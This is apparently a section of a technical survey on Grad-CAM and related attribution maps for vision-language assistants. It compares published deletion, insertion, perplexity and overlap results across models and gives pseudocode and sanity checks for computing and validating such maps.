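| Bousselham and colleagues, 2026 | LLaVA-1.5, BakLLaVA, PaliGemma | One language-model layer, number not given | Final logit of each answer token; maps added up |

Xing and colleagues don't give the layer or the score in their paper or its supplement. Li and colleagues test what amounts to a logit-lens reading, which shows the words each patch resembles, not what the answer depended on. Shen may also have tested this kind of reading. If "final layer" meant the output of the last block, with gradients from the visual positions alone, every map would be blank. But one of Shen's measures divides by the map's standard deviation, which would be zero for a blank map. The maps therefore probably came from the input to that block, or took their channel weights from text positions.

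A method's name does not specify which response it explains. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), which uses LLaVA-CAM as a reference method, points out that this response may be a token's probability, a generated string, an object box or a corrected answer.

Comparisons between models can have the same problem. Cheng and colleagues scored six models on surgical images, but they used Grad-CAM for LLaVA and a form of attention rollout for models with transformer image encoders. Differences in score between two of their models may therefore come partly from the methods used.

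### Deletion and insertion

Xing and colleagues rescaled their deletion and insertion scores so that the original image scores 1 and the fully blurred image scores 0. Each cell in the table gives deletion (lower is better), then insertion (higher is better). IIA (Iterated Integrated Attributions) accumulates gradients along a path from a baseline and repeats this at inner layers. It can't be used on Cambrian because some of that model's encoders aren't transformers.

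| Assistant | Dataset | Grad-CAM | IIA | Xing and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMVP | 0.679 / 0.441 | 0.401 / 0.805 | 0.366 / 0.811 |
| | MMStar | 0.689 / 0.372 | 0.333 / 0.870 | 0.292 / 0.953 |
| | CV-Bench | 0.651 / 0.587 | 0.457 / 0.884 | 0.402 / 0.965 |
| | LLaVA-Bench | 0.685 / 0.379 | 0.371 / 0.824 | 0.358 / 0.864 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | MMVP | 0.341 / 0.501 | 0.576 / 0.551 | 0.305 / 0.778 |
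| | MMStar | 0.406 / 0.550 | 0.621 / 0.578 | 0.317 / 0.870 |
| | CV-Bench | 0.443 / 0.562 | 0.660 / 0.553 | 0.295 / 0.924 |
| | LLaVA-Bench | 0.334 / 0.549 | 0.541 / 0.612 | 0.301 / 0.803 |
| Cambrian-8B | MMVP | 0.416 / 0.513 | – | 0.375 / 0.657 |
| | MMStar | 0.391 / 0.656 | – | 0.334 / 0.860 |
| | CV-Bench | 0.471 / 0.599 | – | 0.340 / 0.849 |
| | LLaVA-Bench | 0.452 / 0.582 | – | 0.372 / 0.786 |

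Their own method wins every comparison, but it searches for the mask that does best at deletion and insertion, so the tests reward exactly what it optimises. Grad-CAM's own scores are more informative when compared with each other. Write $s(S)$ for the rescaled score when the pixels in set $S$ are sharp and the rest blurred, $T_q$ for the top-ranked fraction $q$ of the pixels, and $B_q$ for the bottom-ranked fraction. Then

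$$\text{insertion} = \int_0^1 s(T_q)\,dq, \qquad \text{deletion} = \int_0^1 s(B_q)\,dq$$

provided that deletion replaces pixels with the same blurred image that insertion starts from. A random ranking gives the same value for both, on average. Turning a map upside down swaps them.

On LLaVA-1.5, Grad-CAM's insertion score is below its deletion score on all four datasets (0.441 against 0.679 on MMVP). The maps are therefore worse than random rankings, and inverted maps would have scored better. On LLaVA-OneVision and Cambrian, the insertion score is higher than the deletion score on every dataset, as it should be.

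Several problems could explain the LLaVA-1.5 result. Background patches with very large vectors could have been brightest in the maps, or the averaged channel weights could have had the wrong sign for the object. The maps could also have been blank, in which case the software would have removed pixels in an arbitrary order, such as top to bottom. Without knowing the target layer, a reader can't tell which of these happened or whether a different layer would have fixed it.

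Whether IIA beats Grad-CAM depends on the assistant. On LLaVA-1.5, IIA wins by a wide margin. On LLaVA-OneVision, Grad-CAM does better on all four datasets, with insertion scores further above its deletion scores. IIA's insertion score is below its deletion score on three of the four, when it should be above.

### Perplexity and object overlap

Bousselham and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same assistants. Their faithfulness test removes pixels in steps of 10%, up to 90%, and measures the perplexity of a correct answer $y$ with $T$ tokens:

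$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, I)\Big)$$

A higher perplexity means the model assigns the answer a lower probability. The test divides the perplexity for each damaged image by the perplexity for the original and measures the area under the resulting curve. This area should be large when the most important pixels are removed first and small when the least important are removed first.

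For plausibility, they used Pascal VOC photographs and measured intersection over union (IoU) with the outlined objects, along with the share of the map's total energy that falls inside the outlines. These are the results for raw attention, Grad-CAM and their own method, DEX-AR:

| Assistant | Method | ImageNet, most important removed first (higher is better) | ImageNet, least important removed first (lower is better) | IoU (%) | Energy on objects (%) |
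|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Attention | 2.17 | 1.01 | 19.10 | 16.00 |
| | Grad-CAM | 1.43 | 1.10 | 28.90 | 19.30 |
| | DEX-AR | 2.31 | 0.96 | 36.34 | 27.75 |
| BakLLaVA | Attention | 11.47 | 4.36 | 19.56 | 16.84 |
| | Grad-CAM | 7.49 | 4.39 | 24.36 | 24.76 |
| | DEX-AR | 18.10 | 2.48 | 35.85 | 26.33 |
| PaliGemma | Attention | 1.71 | 1.45 | 20.38 | 16.55 |
| | Grad-CAM | 1.74 | 0.87 | 22.55 | 26.95 |
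| | DEX-AR | 2.71 | 0.90 | 23.55 | 20.43 |

On LLaVA-1.5 and BakLLaVA, which has a similar design but a different language model, Grad-CAM is more plausible than raw attention but less faithful by this measure. On PaliGemma, it is at least as good as attention in every column and better than DEX-AR in two.

If the damage had no effect, the perplexity ratio would stay at 1 and the area would be 0.9. On VQAv2 questions, every method tested on LLaVA-1.5 scored between 0.88 and 0.93 when the most important pixels were damaged first. The answers barely became less likely on average, so Grad-CAM's lead over attention (0.91 against 0.88) means little. Xing and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding questions where the image hardly affected the answer.

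The paper also gives two formulas for the ratio. The appendix divides one perplexity by the other, while the main text applies the exponential function to each perplexity again before dividing. If perplexity rises from 2 to 4, the appendix formula gives 2 and the main-text formula gives about 7.4. Anyone reproducing the numbers needs to check which one the code uses.

Even an uninformative map can score above zero on the overlap measure, because the measure keeps the best of 20 thresholds for each map. A very low threshold selects nearly the whole picture, so the IoU is roughly the share of the picture that the objects cover. Attention scores 19 to 20% on all three assistants, which may be close to what an uninformative map would get.

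### Overlap on captions

Li and colleagues tested captions and descriptions from Qwen2-VL-2B. Their main measure is the harmonic mean of two scores, one for overlap with named objects ($O$) and one for dark maps on function words such as "the" ($F$):

$$\text{combined} = \frac{2\,O\,F}{O+F}$$

| Method | COCO captions: objects / function words / combined | GranDf: objects / function words / combined |
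|---|---|---|
| Attention | 8.20 / 92.87 / 15.07 | 9.60 / 93.56 / 17.42 |
| Layer-CAM | 11.43 / 84.88 / 20.15 | 13.11 / 82.09 / 22.62 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.23 / 51.93 / 30.14 | 17.85 / 62.15 / 27.74 |
| Token Activation Map | 27.37 / 68.44 / 39.10 | 18.65 / 88.97 / 30.83 |

Grad-CAM scores twice as high as attention on COCO captions, and Token Activation Map scores another nine points higher. Both methods start from the same final-state map and token logit here, so the whole gain comes from subtracting other words' maps and smoothing the result. On GranDf, a set of longer descriptions, the object score rises by only 0.8 points, and most of the improvement comes from darker maps for function words.

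Liang and colleagues raised the combined score on COCO captions further, to 44.45, by changing which earlier words the method subtracts and by averaging logit-lens maps from several transformed copies of the image, so that the patch boundaries fall in different places in each copy. Processing the map after computing it can therefore change this score by many points, even if the target layer and the target score stay the same.

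The comparison with Layer-CAM comes closer to testing a formula. Layer-CAM sets negative gradients to zero (a ReLU), then multiplies each activation by its own gradient. If Li and colleagues applied it at the same final state, where the gradient is the word's output vector, it differs from their Grad-CAM only in the ReLU. In that case, the ReLU lowers the object score from 21.23 to 11.43, perhaps because it discards the evidence from pairs of negative gradients and negative activations. They don't say which layer they used for Layer-CAM, so this reading is uncertain.

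The choice of assistant affects the score about as much as the choice of method. Across seven assistants, the Grad-CAM version's combined score on COCO captions ranged from 23.63 for InternVL2.5-2B to 33.43 for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

### A larger model and human attention

Shen, who developed GLIMPSE, tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B on questions from VQA-HAT, a dataset with human attention maps. Normalised Scanpath Saliency (NSS) measures how many standard deviations the model's map is above its own average in the places where people looked most. For deletion and insertion, Shen kept the model's response fixed and changed up to 30% of the image patches.

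| Map | NSS | Rank correlation with human attention | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.485 | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.267 | 0.020 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human attention | – | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

Here Grad-CAM scores worse than attention on NSS and deletion, and almost the same on the other metrics. Human attention maps scored best on both deletion and insertion. For these questions, the regions people considered relevant were, on average, also the ones the model depended on.

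Xing and colleagues got a very different result on the same dataset. Their maps for LLaVA-1.5 had a rank correlation of −0.201 with human attention, and they concluded that assistants can use quite different parts of an image from those people look at. Shen attributes this result to their method, which rewards small, scattered masks. The two papers used different assistants and perhaps different questions, so either the method or the model could explain the difference. But sparse masks are a plausible cause, because a mask can cover just enough of an object to change the answer and leave out most of what a person would mark.

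### Tests on newer models

In the most recent comparison, *VIGOR* (November 2026), Chen, Li and Peng tested 26 open-weight assistants, including Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3. They collected 1,000 images with 31,433 masks for concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and actions. They gave every assistant the same caption for each image, and compared the map for each concept with that concept's mask.

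Of attention, Grad-CAM and the logit lens, attention matched the masks best. That is the opposite of what Li and colleagues and Bousselham and colleagues found with their overlap measures. Even so, the best assistant reached an average precision of only 31.2%, where random maps get 5.8%. (Average precision summarises how well a map separates the mask from the rest of the image across all thresholds.)

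Part of attention's advantage may come from how Chen and colleagues made the masks. They took 18,038 from existing datasets. For the rest, several tools proposed candidates and three assistants voted on them. One tool combined attention maps from assistants, and the voters often chose its proposals for colours, edges and curves. Those masks would favour attention, but there are only 1,993 masks for these simple concepts, so they can't explain much of the overall result.

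The fixed captions make the assistants comparable, but they also limit what we can learn from the benchmark about answers, because each map explains a word that the assistant didn't choose. The masks show what an assistant should rely on, so a low score can mean either that the map is wrong or that it correctly shows the assistant relying on something else.

### Why do the rankings clash?

One reason is that overlap and deletion tests favour different maps. Suppose a dog covers ten patches, but the answer "dog" depends only on the two that show its head. A map that marks only those two has an IoU of 20% with the dog, but deleting them removes the evidence for the answer. A map that marks all ten equally is more plausible, with an IoU of 100%, but less faithful. Its patches are tied, so the two deleted first are an arbitrary pair, and only one of the 45 possible pairs shows the head.

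This fits the results for LLaVA-1.5, where attention does better than Grad-CAM on perturbation but worse on overlap. Token Activation Map shows the same pattern as Grad-CAM across two papers. It scores far above attention in Li and colleagues' overlap test on Qwen2-VL-2B, but below attention in Bousselham and colleagues' perturbation test on LLaVA-1.5 (1.82 against 2.17).

It doesn't explain everything, because the overlap tests also give conflicting results. The more likely reason there is that the methods differ. Li and colleagues' Grad-CAM is a logit-lens map, while Bousselham and colleagues' version multiplies hidden states by their own gradients and applies a ReLU to each channel. The methods called "attention" differ too. Bousselham and colleagues add up attention from all layers, but Chen and colleagues found that attention matched the masks best in the middle-to-late layers and that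 the match fell sharply near the end, so combining all layers includes many that match poorly.

### Are masking tests valid for generated text?

Li and colleagues chose overlap measures partly because they consider masking tests invalid for assistants. A classifier always gives a score for "dog", whichever part of the image is masked, but an assistant may write a different sentence. For example, it might first say "The ears of the dog are erect" and then, with the ears covered, say "A dog is lying on a bed". The second answer doesn't contain "erect", so it has no score for that word to compare with the first.

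That objection applies only if the test generates a new answer each time. The alternative is to keep the original answer and score it again. For a damaged image $I'$, the test gives the model the same question $Q$ and the same preceding words $a_{<t}$, and reads off

$$\log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, I', Q)$$

All four papers that use masking tests here rescore a fixed text. This is possible because the model always gives the word "erect" a probability after "The ears of the dog are", even if it would no longer write that word. Xing and colleagues, Shen, and Liang and colleagues rescore the model's own answer, while Bousselham and colleagues rescore the correct answer from the dataset.

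The dataset's answer may differ from the model's. Bousselham and colleagues mention a picture of a coucal, which an assistant may call "a bird". Their formula for the Grad-CAM map explains the tokens that the model generated, but the test measures the probability of the correct label, so a map that explains "bird" perfectly could still do badly when the label is "coucal". Rescoring the model's own words avoids this mismatch.

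Li and colleagues also object to the amount of computation required. Rescoring reduces it, since one forward pass gives the probabilities of all the answer's tokens. But if each token has its own map, each needs its own set of damaged images. Testing seven tokens at ten levels of damage takes 70 passes per image, which is practical for a sample but slow for a large dataset.

Even with a fixed answer, the preceding words can make a token predictable, so its score stays high however much of the image is removed. The result also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. On MMVP, the method from Xing and colleagues had an insertion score of 0.811 when the replacement was a blurred image, 0.696 with random noise and 0.644 with a blank image. The replacement also affects how their method finds its mask, so the test alone may not account for the whole difference. Still, the difference is larger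 than many of the gaps between methods, and scores from papers that use different replacements aren't comparable.

Deletion results can also be confusing to compare because the scales run in opposite directions. Lower is better in Xing and colleagues' test, where deletion should reduce the answer's score, but higher is better in Bousselham and colleagues' version, where deletion should raise perplexity.

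### Randomisation tests

A map can look convincing without depending on anything the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes testing for this by replacing the model's trained weights with random ones, usually layer by layer from the output downwards, and drawing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the model learned.

None of the four papers in the first table reports such a test for Grad-CAM on an assistant. Li and colleagues ran a related placebo test on Token Activation Map. They replaced the target word's map with the map of a random earlier word, and the object score on COCO captions fell from 27.37 to 6.2. The maps therefore depend on the chosen word, but because the test doesn't change the model's weights, it doesn't show that they depend on how the model reaches its answer.

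The target layer can affect how to interpret a randomisation test. Suppose the map comes from the vision encoder with averaged gradients, and the tester randomises only the language model. The encoder's activations stay the same, so the new map combines the same patterns with different weights. It might still outline a dog in the image, because the outline comes from the encoder. If the map changes little in this test, its shape may depend little on the answer.

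### What the comparisons leave open

No paper in the first table tests Grad-CAM while changing only the layer, or only the score from the logit to the log-probability. The poor result on LLaVA-1.5 could therefore come from Grad-CAM in general, the layer, the score or the method of turning gradients into weights. The better result on LLaVA-OneVision could come from the model or from settings that happened to work better.

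An experiment to separate these causes would use one assistant, one set of fixed answers and one way of damaging the images. For each image, it would produce 12 maps, one for every combination of four layers and three scores, because the best score may depend on the layer.

The closest available evidence is about methods other than Grad-CAM. Shen tested an existing method that multiplies attention by its gradient and passes the result from layer to layer. Using only the last 12 layers instead of all of them raised the NSS from −0.205 to 0.591. The deletion score over the first 30% of patches also improved, falling from 0.896 to 0.719. Changing the layers made a bigger difference than switching from Grad-CAM to raw attention.

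The choice of the last 12 layers does not necessarily also apply to Grad-CAM, because the gradients at the visual tokens shrink towards the end of the model. An attention map from a late layer still shows how much the answer position attends to each visual token in that layer.

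## How can a user run Grad-CAM on an assistant and check the result?

Running Grad-CAM on an assistant takes two passes. In the first, the model generates its answer as usual. In the second, the user feeds the prompt and answer back in with gradients enabled and differentiates the score of one token.

The second pass is needed because generation code usually doesn't record gradients. Users in the forum thread *How to output loss from model.generate()?* removed the setting that disables gradients in Hugging Face's library, but one of them then got an error on the backward pass because some step had overwritten a value it needed. Running the model once over the finished text avoids this error. It also produces the same hidden states as generation, apart from rounding, because no position depends on later ones.

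### The procedure

This pseudocode is for LLaVA-1.5-7B. It computes the map at the projector output, uses the answer token's margin over all other tokens as the score, and doesn't average the gradients.

```
# 1. Generate the answer, without gradients
inputs = processor(image, prompt)
ids = model.generate(inputs, greedy)      # prompt + answer
P = length(inputs.ids)

# 2. Choose answer token i, counting from 0
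t = ids[P + i]
row = P + i - 1                           # the output that predicts t

# 3. Find the visual tokens
visual = positions where ids == image_token_id
check that length(visual) == 576

# 4. Record activations at the target layer
freeze all weights
hook on the projector:
    h = output.detach(), marked as requiring a gradient
    return h                              # the model continues with h

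# 5. Run one pass with gradients on
z = model(ids, inputs.pixels, use_cache=False).logits[row]
z = z in 32-bit precision
score = z[t] - logsumexp(z without entry t)
g = gradient of score with respect to h   # 576 x 4096

# 6. Form the map and restore the grid
M = sum over channels of g * (h - mean of h over patches)
grid = M as 24 rows x 24 columns
```

To use the original Grad-CAM weights, the user replaces step 6 by averaging `g` over the patches, multiplying the average by `h`, summing over the channels and applying the ReLU.

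As of August 2026, `generate` returns the prompt followed by the answer in the LLaVA examples from Hugging Face's documentation, so adding the prompt again would duplicate it. Keeping the token IDs is better than keeping the decoded text, because converting text back to tokens can split words differently.

The row in step 2 is one position before the token it predicts. If the prompt has 620 tokens, numbered 0 to 619, the first answer token is number 620, and the output at position 619 predicts it.

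Step 3 searches for the image placeholder, whose token ID is 32000 by default. Searching is safer than using the fixed positions 35 to 611 from Zhang and colleagues, because Hugging Face's prompt format for LLaVA-1.5 has no system prompt, so the image starts much earlier. If the search finds one placeholder instead of 576, the processor lacks the settings it needs to expand it.

To use a language-model block instead of the projector, the user puts the hook on that block and keeps only the rows of `h` and `g` in `visual`. Some library versions return a block's output in a tuple, which the hook then has to unpack and repack.

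Each additional answer token needs another backward pass, but the user can reuse the forward pass by telling PyTorch to retain the computation graph. If memory is short, the user can set `logits_to_keep` to compute logits only at chosen positions. The rows of the result are then renumbered from zero, so `row` has to change too.

### Faults and their symptoms

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| An error that the score has no gradient | The pass ran with gradients off, or all weights were frozen and no activation was marked |
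| A missing gradient at the target layer | The model doesn't use the layer, or the pass used cached states or a detached copy |
| A gradient of exactly zero at every patch | No later route to the answer, or numbers too small for the format |
| The top token in the chosen row is the word after the target | The row is one too late |
| 4,096 map values instead of 576 | The software confused channels with positions |
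| A vertical edge broken into diagonal pieces | The row length is wrong |

According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, PyTorch records an operation only if at least one input requires a gradient. With frozen weights, it would record nothing, so the hook marks the projector output as requiring a gradient. Because `h` is detached, the backward pass stops there and PyTorch doesn't have to store the encoder's computations. A user who doesn't detach the activation has to call `retain_grad()` or request its gradient directly, because PyTorch otherwise discards the gradients of inner tensors. The model should be in evaluation mode, `eval()`, which only changes how layers such as dropout behave and doesn't turn gradients off.

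During generation, the model caches the keys and values that later positions need for attention, which is easy to miss. If the second pass reuses them, the visual tokens enter as constants and get no gradient. The second pass should therefore process the whole sequence without the cache.

Calling a module's `forward` function silently skips the module's hooks, so Hugging Face advises calling the module itself. Backward hooks also don't report gradients for inputs passed by keyword, according to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register module full backward hook*. The forward hook in the pseudocode avoids this second problem because it captures the tensor itself.

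Hugging Face's LLaVA examples use float16, a 16-bit format whose smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so smaller gradients become zero. PyTorch's *Automatic Mixed Precision examples* (2026) recommends gradient scaling for this problem in training, and the same method works for a heatmap. The user multiplies the score by a factor such as 1,024 before the backward pass, then converts the gradient to 32 bits and divides it by the same factor. Too large a factor causes overflow. Running the model in 32-bit precision avoids both problems but doubles the memory needed for the weights.

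Some fast operations on quantised weights, which are stored in 8 or 4 bits, have no backward pass, so trying to compute gradients raises an error. Where gradients do work, the map explains the quantised model, which may differ slightly from the original. Comparing a few maps and answers from the two models shows how much they differ.

Software written for image classifiers may run on an assistant and still compute the wrong thing. *Layer Attribution*, the documentation for another explanation library, Captum, describes a Grad-CAM function that expects channels in the second dimension of the layer's output. In the projector output, that dimension holds the 576 patches, so the function would average over channels and sum over patches, leaving 4,096 values, one per channel. Code that takes the square root of this count to find the grid size would draw a 64 × 64 picture in which each cell is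 a channel. The encoder's 1,024 channels would likewise make a 32 × 32 picture. Captum's gradient-times-activation function keeps the layer's shape, so summing its result over the last dimension gives one value per patch.

The standard target in *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* has a similar problem. It selects a class by its index in the second dimension. For one image, an assistant's logits form a table of positions by vocabulary tokens, so the same code selects the logit of "yellow" at every position. If the user sums these logits, the visual tokens get gradients from the logits at their own positions, as may have happened with LLaVA-CAM.

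Arranging the values in a grid with the wrong row length doesn't always cause an error. For example, 576 values that belong in 24 rows of 24 also fit into 18 rows of 32. In that arrangement, a vertical post in column 10 would appear in columns 10, 2, 26 and 18 in turn. To test the layout without gradients, the user can paste a bright square into one corner of the image and map how much each visual token changes. The largest changes should appear in that corner. If they appear elsewhere, the token order, the starting position or the row length is probably wrong.

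The map also has to line up with the preprocessed image. Hugging Face says users must set `do_pad=True`, which pads the image to a square, to reproduce the logits of the original LLaVA code. An 800 × 600 pixel photograph then gets 100 pixels of padding above and below, so the top three and bottom three rows of the map lie on padding.

### Does the second pass reproduce the answer?

With greedy decoding, the highest logit in each row from `P - 1` onwards should belong to the next answer token. In "The man is wearing a yellow shirt", an off-by-one error would give "shirt" the highest logit in the row used for "yellow". The map would then explain the logit for a second "yellow" straight after the first.

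The prompt, the image and the row are almost certainly right if every token matches. An isolated mismatch where two logits are nearly equal may be due to rounding. This check doesn't test the map itself.

### Is the gradient nonzero and correct?

The user should look at the raw gradient before forming the map, because a blank map after the ReLU doesn't mean that the gradient is zero. A reply in the forum thread *GradCam* explains that mostly negative gradients can cause a blank map, and suggests inspecting activations and gradients separately.

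A nonzero gradient shows that the score is connected to the layer, but code with the wrong sign or the wrong row would pass too. A small change to one visual token is a better test. With the map in step 6, moving token $p$ a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards the average token should change the score by

$$y(\text{changed}) - y(\text{original}) \approx -\varepsilon M_p$$

If $M_p$ is 0.8, moving the token 1% of the way toward its replacement should lower the score by about 0.008. If it doesn't, the code probably has a mistake, or the precision is too low to measure such a small change. The user can then replace the token completely, with $\varepsilon = 1$. If the score falls by only 0.2 instead of 0.8, the gradient is correct but the straight-line approximation is poor at that patch.

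### Does the map change with the target token?

The user keeps the image, text and row the same and replaces the target token "yellow" with "red" or "wooden". If the two maps are identical, the code may be ignoring the target. Some methods can't pass this test. Cheng shows examples in which raw attention and attention rollout don't distinguish two objects in an image.

Li and colleagues found that related words tend to have similar maps, so similar maps aren't always a sign of failure. An unrelated word makes a clearer comparison.

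A difference between the maps can be equally uninformative. When "Yes" and "No" hold nearly all the probability, each answer's margin is almost exactly the negative of the other's. Their maps before the ReLU are therefore nearly negatives of each other, whatever the model has learned. In that case, comparing the two logit maps is more useful. At best, this check shows that the map is specific to the chosen word, but the highlighted patches could still be wrong.

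### Does the map change with the image?

Next, the user keeps the question and answer fixed and supplies an unrelated image. If the raw map stays exactly the same, the code is probably reusing old activations. If the same few patches are bright for many unrelated images, the model may treat those positions specially, and the user should not read them as evidence about the image.

Checking that the map changes with the image is a weak test. The activations change with the image even if the answer doesn't depend on it, and a simple edge detector would also pass.

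### Does masking the highlighted region lower the score?

This is the only one of these checks that tests whether the highlighted pixels matter. The user masks the brightest patches, for example the top 10% (58 patches), and computes the score of the same answer token after the same preceding words. The drop is

$$\Delta(S) = y(I) - y(I \text{ with region } S \text{ masked})$$

The comparison regions should have the same size and shape as the highlighted one, because a compact mask can hide a whole object while scattered patches leave it recognisable. Shifting the mask to random places does this approximately. With $R$ random regions, the user can report the fraction

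$$\frac{1 + \text{number of random regions with a drop of at least } \Delta(S)}{R + 1}$$

If 2 of 99 random regions lower the score as much as the highlighted one, the fraction is 0.03. This takes about 100 forward passes and no backward passes.

A low fraction shows that the answer depended more on the highlighted region than on most regions of that size, but not that the map ranks the patches within the region correctly. The test is also easy to pass when most of the picture is sky, because almost any map that highlights the foreground would pass. For the man in the yellow shirt, a more demanding test compares masking the shirt with masking an equal area of the yellow SUV.

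The mask can also add new evidence to the image. Bousselham and colleagues fill masked pixels with the dataset's mean colour. On the shirt, that could make "grey" more likely, so the score for "yellow" might fall partly because of the added colour. Repeating the test with a blurred fill shows whether the result depends on the fill colour.

If masking the highlighted region hardly lowers the score, the map may be wrong. Alternatively, another region may contain the same evidence, the preceding words may make the token predictable, or the bright visual token may hold information from elsewhere in the image. Masking everything except the highlighted region can help detect duplicate evidence. If the score stays high, the region was sufficient even though it wasn't necessary.

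### What to report with a map

Implementations of Grad-CAM differ, so the name alone doesn't fully specify the calculation. Captum's version, for example, leaves out the ReLU by default and can use either the input or the output of a layer. The entries below would let another user reproduce a map for the shirt question.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and software | LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the exact checkpoint and library version |
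| Precision | 32-bit, not quantised |
| Image preparation | Padded to a square, resized to 336 × 336 pixels |
| Text | Full prompt and answer, greedy decoding |
| Target layer and hook point | Projector, output |
| Positions averaged | None for the gradients; activations measured against the mean of the 576 visual tokens |
| Target token | "Yellow", first answer token, with its vocabulary number |
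| Target score | Margin over all other tokens, from 32-bit logits |
| ReLU | None; negative values shown in blue |
| Normalisation | Divided by the largest absolute value, with the raw minimum and maximum stated |
| Enlargement | Nearest neighbour, from 24 × 24 |
| Checks | Results of the target, image and masking checks, including the fill and the number of random regions |

If a figure shows only some of the maps, the user should also explain how they chose them.
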